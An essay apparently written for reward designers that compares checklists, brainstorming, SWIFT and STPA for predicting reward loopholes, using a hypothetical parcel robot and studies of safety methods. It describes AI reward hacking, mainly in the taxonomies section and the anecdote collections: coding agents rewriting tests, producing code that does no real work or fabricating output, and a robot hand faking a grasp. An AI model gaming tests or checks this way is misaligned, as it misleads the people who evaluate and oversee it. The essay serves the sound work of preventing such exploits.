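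Defenders answer that a team needn't pursue every scenario. Each one leads back to a hazard and a loss, so the team can begin with the losses it most wants to prevent, as Mylius did. But for reward loopholes, a designer also needs to know whether training is likely to find the exploit, and *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* notes that STPA does not focus on likelihood. The designer has to assess likelihood separately, by working out how much reward each exploit would earn. This took a few lines of arithmetic for the dropped parcels, but for a humanoid robot or a coding agent it could mean running a simulation for every scenario.

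## The case for checklists of known exploits

Guide words and control-loop analysis can both produce long lists of possible exploits without showing which ones an agent is likely to find during training. A checklist starts from exploits that some agent has already found, and the reviewer asks whether any of them could happen again under a new reward function.

The main argument for checklists is that designers keep making the same mistakes. The CoastRunners boat and the StarCraft agents both found a reward they could collect repeatedly without getting closer to winning. Dharna and colleagues describe a third case in NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player has to bring an amulet from the bottom to the surface. Agents succeed too rarely to learn from success alone, so researchers usually train them on the game's score, which includes points for killing monsters and collecting gold. In a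 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters. A reviewer who remembered the CoastRunners case could have predicted this from the scoring rule. The prediction wouldn't have provided a better reward, but it would have given the designers a reason to measure progress separately from the score.

A reviewer also needs little training and no control diagram to use a checklist. Someone designing their first reward function can use one to draw on the experience of people who have designed dozens.

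### Collections of anecdotes

In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, merged several existing lists of misbehaving AI systems into one spreadsheet. It began with 30 examples, and readers later submitted 20 more through an online form. Krakovna checked that each was a case of specification gaming and excluded behaviour that was merely surprising. Other people had already found and summarised most of the cases, so creating and updating the list took her only about ten hours in its early years.

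Krakovna found the list useful in conversation because people who hear a single example tend to reply that the designer could simply close that loophole. Each loophole may look obvious in hindsight, but few designers would think of all fifty unaided, which is also a reason to write them down.

*AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna and colleagues, is smaller but more carefully documented. It contains 26 anecdotes, not all about reward hacking, and 16 of them are new first-hand accounts from researchers. In one, people watched a robot hand through a single camera and judged whether it was holding an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding it. In another, a system called PAIRED earned reward for designing tasks on which one agent outscored another. It seems to have learned to tell the two agents apart, and then made the task easier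 for one and harder for the other.

Both collections depend on what people choose to report. Dharna and colleagues note that researchers share these stories as cautionary tales or amusing anecdotes. A robot that quietly neglects part of its job makes a dull story, so it is less likely to be reported. The number of entries for each kind of exploit is therefore a poor guide to how common it is.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

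Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, wrote a checklist that reviewers can apply directly. Its eight "sanity checks" amount to these questions:

1. Does the reward function encourage particular ways of behaving, instead of only measuring outcomes?
2. Does it ever prefer a run that people agree is worse?
3. Does it accept more risk than people would?
4. Do trained agents misbehave in a way that the reward encourages?
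5. Is a desired outcome missing?
6. Do two terms measure the same outcome?
7. Did the designers tune the reward by trial and error?
8. Does the published description leave out part of the task, such as when an episode ends?

Failing any of the first four checks suggests a defect, while failing one of the last four is only a warning. The fourth check requires a trained agent, so reviewers can't use it before training.

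Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, most from leading conferences and journals. They examined ten in detail, usually after writing to the researchers for missing information. On the first check, 13 of the 19 had rewards for driving habits, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. These habits are usually good, but a penalty for changing lanes would also discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

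For the second check, they compared a drive that crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

The third check is to calculate how often a car could crash before the reward function scored driving below staying parked. Suppose a reward function gives 100 points for completing a 10 km trip, 0 for staying parked and −100 for crashing halfway. It passes the second check, but a car that crashes on every other trip, or once every 15 km, averages 0 points, the same as a parked car. For driving and parking to score equally at one crash per 100,000 km, the designer would have to set the crash penalty at about a million points.

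None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's. A car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimated for such drivers would have been acceptable under the strictest one. One of the nine came from a racing video game, so it is unfair to judge it by road-safety standards.

Knox and colleagues argue that the true reward function should have the right penalty, even if a severe one could teach a beginner never to move. They say designers can soften the penalty at the start of training and raise it as the driving improves.

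This is strong evidence that published reward functions contain defects that a few lines of arithmetic can expose, but weaker evidence that checklists find exploits. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the trained agents' behavior, perhaps because the designers had already removed them through trial and error, which all eight groups that described their design process had used. The audit also had no comparison group of experts working without the checks, so some of its success may be due to the people who carried it out.

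Some of the questions are also much harder than others. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating reward functions, but argues that it is impractical to check by hand whether a driving reward encourages undesired behaviour. Comparing a crash with a parked car is easy because somebody has already chosen the two runs. Checking for undesired behaviour means finding an unknown run that scores too well, which is the problem the designer started with.

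### Taxonomies of reward hacking

Since 2025 researchers have published several taxonomies that could serve as checklists. The most detailed comes from Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. They built TRACE, a set of 517 transcripts of coding sessions that tests whether language models can recognise reward hacking. Its 54 types of exploit fall into ten groups, according to what the exploit targets:

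| Target | Groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Test modification, test case targeting, coverage gaming | Replacing a meaningful check with one that always passes |
| Quality of the code | Degenerate implementations, complexity gaming, style manipulation | Adding more comments than code |
| Sources of information | Information leakage, tool abuse | Searching the web for the exact problem and copying the answer |
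| Running system | Runtime manipulation, timing and resource exploitation | Filling a cache with the expected results |

A reviewer can check many of these types quickly, for example by asking whether the agent has permission to edit the test files. Others need more judgment, such as adding comments, which raises the reward only if the reward function measures something that comments affect. The list also includes using compiler errors to work out a solution and adapting example code from the task description, both of which honest programmers do every day. A team that applied all 54 types literally would record many false alarms.

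Other taxonomies are broader or cover different systems. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) takes its categories from earlier research and adds warning signs and examples. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) classifies what three language models did when told to look for ways to pass command-line tasks without solving them as intended. *HARVE* (2026) covers reward models, which are learned systems that score written answers. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines data from eleven public sources, including TRACE and *Terminal Wrench*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts exploits by where they act, for example on superficial features of an answer, on the evaluator or on the environment.

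| Taxonomy | Size | Detail | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shihab and colleagues | 6 categories | Broad, for any reinforcement learning | Earlier research |
| Deshpande and colleagues | 54 types in 10 groups | Specific coding tricks | Extends Shihab and colleagues with other papers on code |
| Bercovich and colleagues | 11 categories | Strategies for command-line tasks | 3,632 recorded hacks |
| *HARVE* | 13 types in 5 categories | Flaws in written answers, many of them legal | Partly an existing set of misleading answers |
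| Quan and colleagues | 6 categories | Broad, for language models | Behaviour in eleven datasets |
| *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* | 4 levels | Very broad | Theory of how exploits arise |

Bercovich and colleagues classified recorded hacks, so their counts can help a reviewer decide where to start. The most common category, code that passes the tests but does no real work, applied to 2,243 of the 3,632 hacks, or 62 per cent. Fabricated output came next, with 1,071. These frequencies may differ in ordinary training, where nobody asks the model to cheat. TRACE can't provide such counts because Deshpande and colleagues had a language model write the transcripts to match the taxonomy.

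### From anecdotes to questions

An anecdote describes what happened in one environment, so a reviewer has to generalise it before it is useful in another. Six steps are enough:

1. Write down what the designer wrongly assumed. For the boat, it was that hitting targets meant making progress along the course.
2. Take out the details of the setting. "Target" becomes "rewarded event".
3. Merge the cases that share an assumption, such as the boat, the StarCraft shields and the NetHack monsters.
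4. Turn the assumption into a question that inspection or arithmetic can answer. "Is the reward robust?" is too vague.
5. Apply each question to every reward term, every sensor and the rule for ending an episode.
6. Leave room for findings that don't fit any question, and add new questions when the list misses something.

The chemical industry has a similar method, which Alder and Hill describe in *Walkdown Hazard Identification for Process Plant (WHIPP)*. Inspectors walk around a plant with one of its operators, using a checklist of prompts such as "corrosion" and "overfilling of vessels". They also record any hazard outside the checklist's categories. Alder and Hill's company refined the prompts over five years of projects.

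They recommend walking around the plant partly because an old plant's drawings are often out of date. This could help with a weakness of both HAZOP and STPA, which tend to miss whatever the documents or diagrams leave out. A reward designer can do much the same by exploring the simulator with a checklist. Somebody who did this in CoastRunners could have seen the targets reappear.

Here is a short checklist for the parcel robot:

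| Known cases | Question | Answer for the parcel robot |
|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners, StarCraft, NetHack | Can the agent trigger a rewarded event repeatedly without making progress? | Yes. Waving one parcel returns 1,200. |
| Robot hand in front of the camera | Can the agent produce the evidence of success without the success? | Yes. It can scan a parcel and drop it on the floor. |
| Rewritten tests | Can the agent alter whatever measures its performance? | Possibly. It might push the scanner round to face the queue. |
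| PAIRED | Can one learning system help another to score? | No. Only one system is learning. |
| Driving rewards | Does a harmful run score higher than doing nothing? | Yes. A collision on every trip returns 50, and standing still returns −50. |

As with the guide words, catching the waving proves little. Turning the scanner is a more interesting find because the guide-word table had no entry for it. If that cut each trip from 25 steps to 10, the robot could make 50 scans in an episode instead of 20, still without delivering anything.

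The last question also shows how small the collision penalty is. A robot that makes 20 deliveries would have to hit something 40 times before standing still scored as well. The penalty would have to exceed 200 points for a single collision to make such an episode score worse than standing still. That would be far too much for a harmless knock, which the contact sensor can't distinguish from a serious collision.

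The checklist misses the parcels with bad labels. Suppose the scanner can't read one label in ten and the queue is long. A robot that delivers every parcel in turn gets 18 reads from 20 deliveries and returns 130. A robot that leaves the bad labels behind gets 20 reads and returns 150, so training favours leaving them. The five questions cover harm and reward or evidence that the agent can obtain improperly, but not whether some of the work earns nothing. The guide word NO led to this finding immediately.

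Knox and colleagues' check for missing outcomes might have helped, but the reward function appears to cover deliveries, so a reviewer could easily have missed the problem. The designer can now add a question about unrewarded work, which will help with the next robot. But a demonstration like this one is easy to rig, because anyone who already knows the loopholes can write a checklist that catches all of them or misses any they choose.

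### Are new exploits variants of old ones?

Defenders of checklists argue that most new exploits are variants of old ones, in response to the objection that a checklist finds only what has already happened. Some indirect evidence supports their claim.

Quan and colleagues found that the behaviour in their eleven datasets fell into six recurring categories: output style gaming, sycophancy, evaluation gaming, environment exploitation, reward tampering and deception. All 54 types in TRACE also fit into these categories. However, they were chosen after the datasets had been surveyed, and broad categories will fit almost anything. Quan and colleagues define evaluation gaming as passing an automated check without a genuine solution, which describes a large share of all coding exploits but doesn't help a reviewer find one.

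Their second result is more informative. For each of six datasets, they trained a language model to recognise hacks using the other five, then tested it on the one left out. The training improved detection in five of the six cases, which suggests that exploits collected by different research groups have something in common that a model can learn. But the model was judging finished transcripts, and recognising an exploit that has already happened is much easier than predicting it from a reward function.

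Bercovich and colleagues found that a few strategies accounted for most of the hacks, as defenders of checklists would expect. But the exploits were specific to each task and did not come from a flaw in the shared testing software, so no single repair would remove them. A reviewer whose checklist includes "code that does no real work" still has to notice that a given task's tests would accept such code.

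Lists also transfer poorly between domains. The exploit types in *HARVE* include citing invented court cases, padding an answer with Latin maxims and reversing the burden of proof. These resemble coding exploits in a very general way, since each makes bad work look good, but a list of ways to tamper with tests would not lead a reviewer to look for Latin maxims.

Fixing one exploit can also lead to a different kind of exploit. Dharna and colleagues report that after the StarCraft researchers stopped their agents from farming shields, the agents broke the simulator. A checklist that covered only repeatable rewards would have missed this, but one that also covered simulator bugs might have caught it.

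A direct test would be to freeze a checklist on a certain date and give it to reviewers along with reward functions whose exploits were discovered later. The share of those exploits that the reviewers predicted would show how well old cases help predict new ones. None of the evidence above comes from such a test. That evidence makes the defenders' reply plausible for broad categories within one domain, but doesn't settle whether it holds for the narrower types that a reviewer can look for.

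People may also rely on a checklist instead of thinking. Primatech warns, without giving figures, that HAZOP teams often define what a design should do by picking parameters from a checklist, and that this probably causes them to miss scenarios. A reward designer under time pressure could easily do the same and treat a completed list as proof that the reward function is sound.

Checklists are more likely to miss hazards in complicated systems. Alder and Hill found WHIPP most useful on fairly simple to moderately complicated plants, and say that its advantage over HAZOP shrinks as plants become more complex. At one refinery, they used it as a first pass to decide which units might need a full HAZOP. They allow inspectors to record hazards outside the listed categories, but the inspectors still have to think of those hazards themselves.

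## The case for free brainstorming

If a hazard isn't on any checklist, somebody has to think of it unaided. People who know a system well usually have suspicions about it already. The argument for free brainstorming is that a review should give them as much time as possible to pursue those suspicions.

Some suspicions depend on knowledge that no generic prompt contains. Suppose the parcel robot's designer has stopped the waving by rewarding only the first read of each barcode. Someone who has worked in a warehouse might point out that people reuse boxes and leave the old label on, so one box can carry two barcodes and earn 20 points. If turning the box round takes 2 extra steps and the queue holds plenty of reused boxes, the robot can deliver 18 of them in 500 steps for a return of 310. Delivering 20 ordinary parcels gives a return of only 150, so training would favour leaving them behind.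 The guide word MORE might lead a team to ask about extra barcodes, but somebody would still need to know that reused boxes can carry old labels.

Free discussion also saves time. In the guide-word table for the parcel robot, 26 of the 44 combinations led to nothing. At two minutes each, that is nearly an hour the team could have spent checking its best ideas. In Relias Media's *A new way to figure out what went wrong*, Alan Card, who promotes the structured what-if technique (SWIFT) in healthcare, sees no sign that the extra hours FMEA takes bring better results. However, that isn't evidence that a quicker method finds as much.

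A designer could also invite people practised at getting round rules, such as security testers or speed-runners, who look for unintended shortcuts through video games. They might well spot exploits the designer would miss. But they could also use guide words, so this is an argument for inviting them rather than for free brainstorming.

### How prompts can narrow attention

Prompts may also discourage people from thinking of anything the prompts leave out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people diagrams of reasons why a car might not start, with branches such as "fuel system defective" and "all other problems". Some versions had fewer branches than others. If a diagram omits the causes of 30 in every 100 breakdowns, a careful reader should add those 30 to "all other problems", but people were "quite insensitive" to what was missing. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled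 Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject adjusted better, but still not enough.

A reward designer could misjudge a checklist's coverage in the same way, but these experiments tested how people judge a list of faults, not how many new faults they can find.

Luo and Toubia (2015), in *Improving Online Idea Generation Platforms and Customizing the Task Structure*, asked 407 people to suggest uses for QR codes, which were still fairly new in the United States, and showed some of them six examples first. Other people rated the ideas, and each participant's score was the sum of the ratings. Examples raised the scores of people who knew little about technology by about 0.25 standard deviations but lowered those of knowledgeable people by about 0.28.

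Luo and Toubia attribute this to experts being more likely to get stuck on the examples. They cite earlier research in which people stayed stuck even after being told not to copy them. A checklist of known exploits consists of examples, so it seems sensible to let experts write down their own ideas before they read it. The effects are small, though, and inventing uses for a barcode differs from finding defects.

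### What-If and SWIFT

In safety engineering, the closest equivalent to free brainstorming is the What-If review. Nolan's handbook for the oil and chemical industries, *Application of HAZOP and What-If Safety Review* (1994), traces it to the 1960s, when companies such as the oil firm SOHIO were asking "what if" questions about their plants. They mostly did this aloud and informally, so less documentation survives than for HAZOP.

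In a pure What-If review, people who know the plant discuss whatever comes to mind. Nolan considers this quick, flexible and easy to run, and says that experience and insight together can uncover hazards that aren't obvious. But he warns that reviewers usually can't rely on it to find unrecognised hazards. Their experience can be out of date, as when engineers with 25 or 30 years' practice on old control systems review a new one. Most What-If reviews in the industry therefore add a checklist.

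SWIFT turns this combination into a procedure. UK Ministry of Defence's *SWIFT*, a guidance page, describes these main steps:

1. The leader gathers a team of four to eight people and prepares a checklist from accident reports, standards and similar sources.
2. The leader divides the system into sections, which are usually larger than in a HAZOP. A ship's whole propulsion system can be one section.
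3. The team takes one category at a time, such as "measurement errors", and brainstorms questions about it. It writes down as many as it can before answering any, because interruptions make people forget ideas.
4. When the ideas run out, the leader uses the checklist to prompt more questions.
5. The team answers each question by working out the consequences, noting the safeguards and recommending changes if necessary.
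6. After the last category, the leader asks whether anything else comes to mind.

The worked example is a transfer of fuel between ships, which the ministry also uses to explain HAZOP. The team asks what would happen if the pump casing failed in cold weather, and recommends checking that the pump isn't made of cast iron, which can crack in the cold. It also asks what would happen if one of the ships had to manoeuvre in an emergency. A HAZOP team could find both problems by looking for causes of "no flow", but it would still have to think of the weather and the manoeuvre.

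The ministry advises teams to brainstorm before using the checklist because the checklist could otherwise become a "cheat sheet" and stifle creativity. The guide is inconsistent about how to prevent this. One passage tells the leader to circulate the checklist before the first session, and another says not to hand it out at all. Luo and Toubia's results favour withholding it, at least from experts.

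SWIFT can be used alongside slower methods such as FMEA. *Beyond FMEA* (Card, Ward and Clarkson, 2012) suggests that a hospital could use SWIFT alone or as one stage of a longer review, to make more efficient use of FMEA.

### A scale of structure

The difference between structured and unstructured methods is one of degree:

| Method | Division of the target | Prompts | When the team moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
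| Free brainstorming | None | None | When ideas or time run out |
| What-If | Often into tasks | "What if" | When nobody has another question |
| What-If with a checklist | Often into tasks | "What if" and a list of questions | At the end of the list |
| SWIFT | Into large sections | Categories, then a checklist | After each category |
| HAZOP | Into small sections | Every sensible guide word for every parameter | After the last guide word |

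Even an ordinary What-If review usually has some structure. According to ASSP's *What If* (2020), an article from a professional society for safety specialists, the team traditionally breaks an activity into tasks before brainstorming.

A published trial of HAZOP against What-If may compare a lot of structure with a little, and one of SWIFT against the healthcare version of FMEA certainly compares two structured methods. If the two arms of such a trial do equally well, that doesn't show that a team with no prompts would have done as well.

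### Groups and individuals

Alex Osborn, who invented brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that an average person can think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. To test this, psychologists compare groups that talk together with "nominal groups", whose members work alone. The researchers pool the nominal group members' ideas and count duplicates only once. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, all of which tested pairs, showed no difference.

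In their first experiment, Diehl and Stroebe gave 48 school students 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign workers. On average, four students talking together produced 28 different ideas, while four working alone produced a combined 74.5. The students working alone also had more good ideas, 9.5 against 2.5. Ideas counted as good if they got the top rating for either originality or feasibility and at least the second-highest for the other. Average quality hardly differed, so the students working alone had more good ideas mainly because they had more ideas.

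Diehl and Stroebe then looked for the cause of the gap between groups and individuals. Fear of judgment clearly matters, since students working alone produced about 26 ideas per topic when they expected judges or fellow students to assess them, and about 47 when they didn't. But in a third experiment, with 64 students, this fear didn't explain the gap.

The fourth experiment tested the effect of taking turns. Sixty students suggested ways to reduce unemployment. Some worked in separate rooms with lights that showed when another group member was speaking.

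| Condition | Average number of different ideas from four people |
|---|---|
| Talking together in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing each other | 38 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, not hearing each other | 46 |
| Separate rooms, ignoring the lights | 103 |
| Working alone without lights | 106 |

In Diehl and Stroebe's study, students who had to wait for a turn produced about half as many ideas, whether or not they could hear each other. Lack of time alone doesn't explain the drop, because talk filled only 73 per cent of the session when the students met in one room. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that waiting may stop people developing new thoughts, or that people feel less pressure to keep going when others can talk. They recommend that people produce ideas alone and then meet to discuss and evaluate them.

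Later research mostly supports this. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Mullen, Johnson and Salas, 1991) combined earlier studies and found that groups did worse in both quantity and quality, especially when they were large. *Individual and group electronic brainstorming in an industrial setting* (Dornburg, Hendrickson and Davidson, 2008) tested employees working by computer on a real problem in their organisation. Individuals produced at least as many ideas as groups, and better ones.

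None of these people were looking for defects. Whether an idea is good also depends partly on who rates it, whereas a designer can often confirm a reward loophole with arithmetic. Fiore and Schooler's *Convergent or Divergent Problem Space Search* still gives some reason to expect a similar result for loopholes. In their experiments, individuals searched more broadly than groups when a problem was ill-structured, but the two searched equally well when it was well-structured and had a constrained solution. Listing loopholes is more like an ill-structured problem, because nobody knows what a complete list would contain.

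Meetings may also be a poor way to choose which ideas to pursue. *Productivity is not enough* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006) found that nominal groups produced more ideas, and more original ones. But *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), a review of three decades of research, concludes that when people choose among ideas, they prefer feasible ones to original ones. A team that votes on its findings could therefore discard a strange but high-reward exploit. It is safer to work out how much reward each exploit would earn.

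### Splitting the question

Dividing a problem into parts also seems to help. *Process Structuring in Electronic Brainstorming* (1996) reports two experiments in which people brainstormed by computer, the first with business students and the second with senior executives. Some groups received a whole question at once, and others received it in three parts, one at a time. In both experiments, the groups given the parts produced 60 per cent more ideas. The paper attributes this to time limits making people work faster and to the split question spreading their attention more evenly.

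Luo and Toubia also split their question for some participants, asking separately about QR codes on paper, cartons and screens. This raised scores by about 1.03 standard deviations among knowledgeable people and about 0.57 among less knowledgeable people. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, because every idea added to the total. Participants averaged fewer than two ideas each, so asking three times could easily have produced more.

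Even Osborn, who invented brainstorming, wanted some structure. Luo and Toubia point out that he recommended splitting problems into parts. A reward designer can follow his advice with little effort by holding a short free brainstorm on each reward term and another on the rule for ending an episode.

Working in a group and working without structure are separate variables. Diehl and Stroebe gave their groups and individuals the same brainstorming rules, so their results are evidence against meetings rather than free brainstorming. HAZOP teams also meet and take turns to speak, so they may lose ideas in the same way. Four people could instead each apply the guide words separately and then pool their findings. If experimenters compare a HAZOP meeting with individuals brainstorming alone, they won't know whether the guide words or the meeting caused any difference in results.

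### A brainstorm on the parcel robot

As an illustration, not a record of a real session, suppose a few engineers read the parcel robot's original reward function and write down whatever occurs to them. Their first ideas would probably include these:

- The robot waves one parcel at the scanner all day.
- It shows the scanner a loose label instead of a parcel.
- It scans parcels and throws them on the floor.
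- It stands still so that it never hits anything.
- It rushes about and knocks people over.

The list is a good start for ten minutes' work, and only one item, standing still, is clearly a false alarm. If one of the engineers had worked in a warehouse, it might also include the boxes with two labels.

The engineers would be less likely to mention the bug in the rule for ending an episode, the ineffective step penalty or the parcels with unreadable labels. These problems are less vivid than a robot throwing parcels, and most of them don't involve the robot doing anything odd. Spending a few minutes on each element of the reward function would probably reveal some of them.

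Other people would also find it hard to check the list for gaps. The Ministry of Defence warns that reviewers struggle to spot oversights in a what-if analysis because it has no formal structure to check against. Someone reading the engineers' list couldn't tell whether they had considered the end of the episode and found nothing wrong, or had never thought about it. A dash in the guide-word table would at least show that someone had considered it.

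## Which method finds more? Trials in safety engineering

Gaps in a brainstormed list are hard to see, but they count against brainstorming only if another method would have filled them. Safety engineers have compared methods by applying them to the same system. Most of these comparisons are between structured methods, and they measure success in very different ways.

### Students with three methods

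In the most carefully controlled comparison, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) trained 21 students at the University of Stuttgart to use STPA, FMEA and fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to its causes). The students then listed safety requirements for software, meaning what the software must or must not do to keep the system safe.

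The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time:

| System | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train doors (simple) | Group C | Group B | Group A |
| Anti-lock brakes (medium) | Group B | Group A | Group C |
| Aircraft collision warning (complex) | Group A | Group C | Group B |

This is a good design because each group uses every method once and every method is applied to each system once, so an unusually able group or an easy system can't favour one method. The students had two hours of training in each method and up to two hours for each analysis. They wrote down requirements individually and then merged them into a group list.

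| Method | Mean share of requirements | Median share of types | Mean time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.60 | 94 |
| Fault trees | 0.231 | 0.30 | 88 |

STPA clearly produced the most requirements. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which normally means the share of a reference list, such as a set of confirmed loopholes, that a method found. They had no such list, so they divided each method's requirements by the total that all three methods produced. The three figures add up to exactly 1. If two groups had found the same requirement and the researchers had counted it only once in the total, the sum would have been more than 1. So either the groups never found the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or the total includes duplicates.

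A large share of the total can go with low recall. Suppose three teams study the parcel robot, which has 20 real loopholes, and produce 100 findings between them:

| Team | Findings | Share of all findings | Real loopholes found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | 0.44 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| B | 33 | 0.33 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| C | 23 | 0.23 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Precision is the share of a team's findings that are real. Team A has the longest list, but team B found more of the loopholes and wasted less of the designer's time. We can't tell from the Stuttgart results whether STPA's list was like team A's, because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner don't report checking whether the requirements were correct or necessary.

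The STPA groups also worked 23 per cent longer than the FMEA groups, so although STPA's share of the requirements was about 36 per cent larger, its lead per minute was only about 10 per cent. Its lead per minute over fault trees was still about 45 per cent. The time limit could have affected the results in either direction. The STPA groups used an average of 116 of their 120 minutes, so they may have had to stop early. The FMEA groups finished with 26 minutes to spare and might have found more if they had been told to continue.

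Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's statistical tests favour STPA for overall effectiveness, with p-values of 0.021 against FMEA and 0.001 against fault trees. The first figure means that if STPA and FMEA were equally effective, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 2 per cent of the time. But there were only nine group reports, and the test assumes that they are independent. Shares of the same total can't be independent, since a longer STPA list reduces the shares of the other two methods.

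The measure of types probably favours STPA. The researchers sorted the requirements into types such as missing input, wrong output and missing feedback, which they took partly from a NASA guidebook and partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws. STPA directs its users' attention to these flaws. Even so, its lead over FMEA was small, with means of 0.70 and 0.63.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner acknowledge that students may not represent professionals. This matters less for reward designers, most of whom would also be trying these methods for the first time. The students rated the three methods about equally easy to use and understand, which is mildly encouraging for anyone put off by STPA's diagrams and vocabulary.

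### Similar totals, different hazards

A second study of the two methods, *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017), looked at which hazards each one found in a system that warns a driver of an imminent collision and brakes if the driver doesn't react. The first author had already analysed the system with STPA. The second author then analysed it with FMEA, using the same documents but without seeing the STPA results. The two analyses took roughly the same amount of time, though nobody measured this precisely.

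STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21, but many of them were different. For example, only STPA found that the car might keep its engine power during automatic braking because the signal to switch off the engine was missing, and only FMEA found that an attacker might impersonate one of the system's measuring devices.

Sulaman and colleagues report 13 hazards in common, 9 that only STPA found and 8 that only FMEA found. In their detailed matching, however, the 13 shared FMEA hazards correspond to only 11 STPA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards were each broad enough to match two from FMEA. By this count, FMEA missed 11 of STPA's 22 hazards, or half, and STPA missed 8 of FMEA's 21, or 38 per cent.

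This gives STPA a slight advantage, but a different analyst applied each method, so nobody can separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of industry experience, and the STPA analyst had five years of research experience. The analysts themselves also matched the lists. Sulaman and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the methods found different types of hazard, not which method found more.

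The results only partly support the claim by advocates of STPA that it is especially good at finding software errors and unsafe interactions between components. Software was involved in about 72 per cent of the hazards that only STPA found, but also in 62 per cent of those that only FMEA found. Unsafe interactions accounted for two of the STPA-only hazards (18 per cent) and none of the FMEA-only ones. STPA gave a fuller account of causes. Its prompts led the analyst to consider late or missing messages for many of the hazards, while the FMEA analyst often wrote something as general as "software failure".

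For reward functions, a fuller account of causes could be more useful than one or two extra hazards, because it can show the designer where to add a sensor, as it did for the parcel robot.

Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other, since neither found everything. They also describe an earlier experiment in which Stålhane and Sindre compared FMEA with misuse cases, written accounts of how somebody could make a system do something unwanted. Misuse cases worked better for failures involving users, and FMEA for failures inside the system. These results support using two methods, and some engineers working on digital controls for nuclear plants have proposed combining STPA with fault trees. But a second method takes more time, and a second person using the first method might have added just as many hazards, a possibility Sulaman and colleagues did not test.

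### A fire that HAZOP missed

Neither of these comparisons checked its findings against real events. Jamal and colleagues did so in a study at a fertilizer plant, published in 2022. Leveson, who describes the study in some detail, considers it the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP so far.

Before the plant opened, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP of the system that removes carbon dioxide, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The study produced 436 actions, many of them about alarms, automatic shutdowns and operating procedures. But the team missed the need to cut off the supply of seal gas when a unit called the methanator shut down automatically. Nobody had provided for this, and the omission contributed to a hydrogen fire after the plant opened.

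Qualified STPA analysts later studied the same system. They knew nothing about the fire and could use only information available before the plant opened. According to Leveson, they identified the causes of the fire and the changes that would have prevented it. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time, so it used less than a quarter of the working hours if everybody attended throughout. It was also less familiar with the plant.

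This success is impressive, and it answers Leveson's complaint about inexperienced STPA teams. This kind of success also matters for reward functions, because missing logic caused the fire and also causes the parcel robot to drop parcels.

However, HAZOP could not have done better than STPA, because the study tested both methods against an incident that the HAZOP was already known to have missed. They could only have tied, if the STPA team had missed it too. The plant's owners presumably acted on many of the 436 recommendations, but any fires that the HAZOP prevented this way left no trace. The same could happen with the parcel robot. Suppose a HAZOP leads the designer to stop the waving, and the robot then learns to drop parcels on the floor. Somebody who judged the HAZOP only by what went wrong in training would count the dropped parcels as a miss and give it no credit for stopping the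 waving.

In a fairer test, researchers would select several plants before anyone knew what the HAZOPs had missed, and both teams would analyse each plant before it opened. The test would also need more than one incident, because a single fire can't show how often STPA would do better.

The blinding may also have been imperfect. The STPA team could ask questions about the system, and Leveson says the answers contained only information from before the fire. She doesn't say who answered, and someone who knew about the fire could still have given more careful answers to questions close to its cause. Being asked to reanalyse one part of a plant could also have suggested to the team that something had gone wrong there.

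Leveson doesn't say how many recommendations the STPA team made, either. A team with 1,000 recommendations would have been more likely to include the right one than a team with 50, but the designer would have had more work to find it. The account also lists many other weaknesses in the HAZOP, such as missing feedback and conflicting commands from different controllers. These resemble the causes that STPA tells analysts to look for, and Leveson mentions only the one fire as confirmation.

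John Thomas, who co-developed STPA, co-wrote the study, so an independent team should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on the result.

### Does STPA find everything that other methods find?

The *STPA Handbook* makes the strongest claim for any of these methods. Leveson and Thomas write that researchers have compared STPA with HAZOP, fault trees and other traditional methods many times. They claim that in every case STPA found all the causal scenarios the other methods did, and many more, with much less time and effort. In a footnote, they refer readers to presentations at MIT's STPA workshops for evidence.

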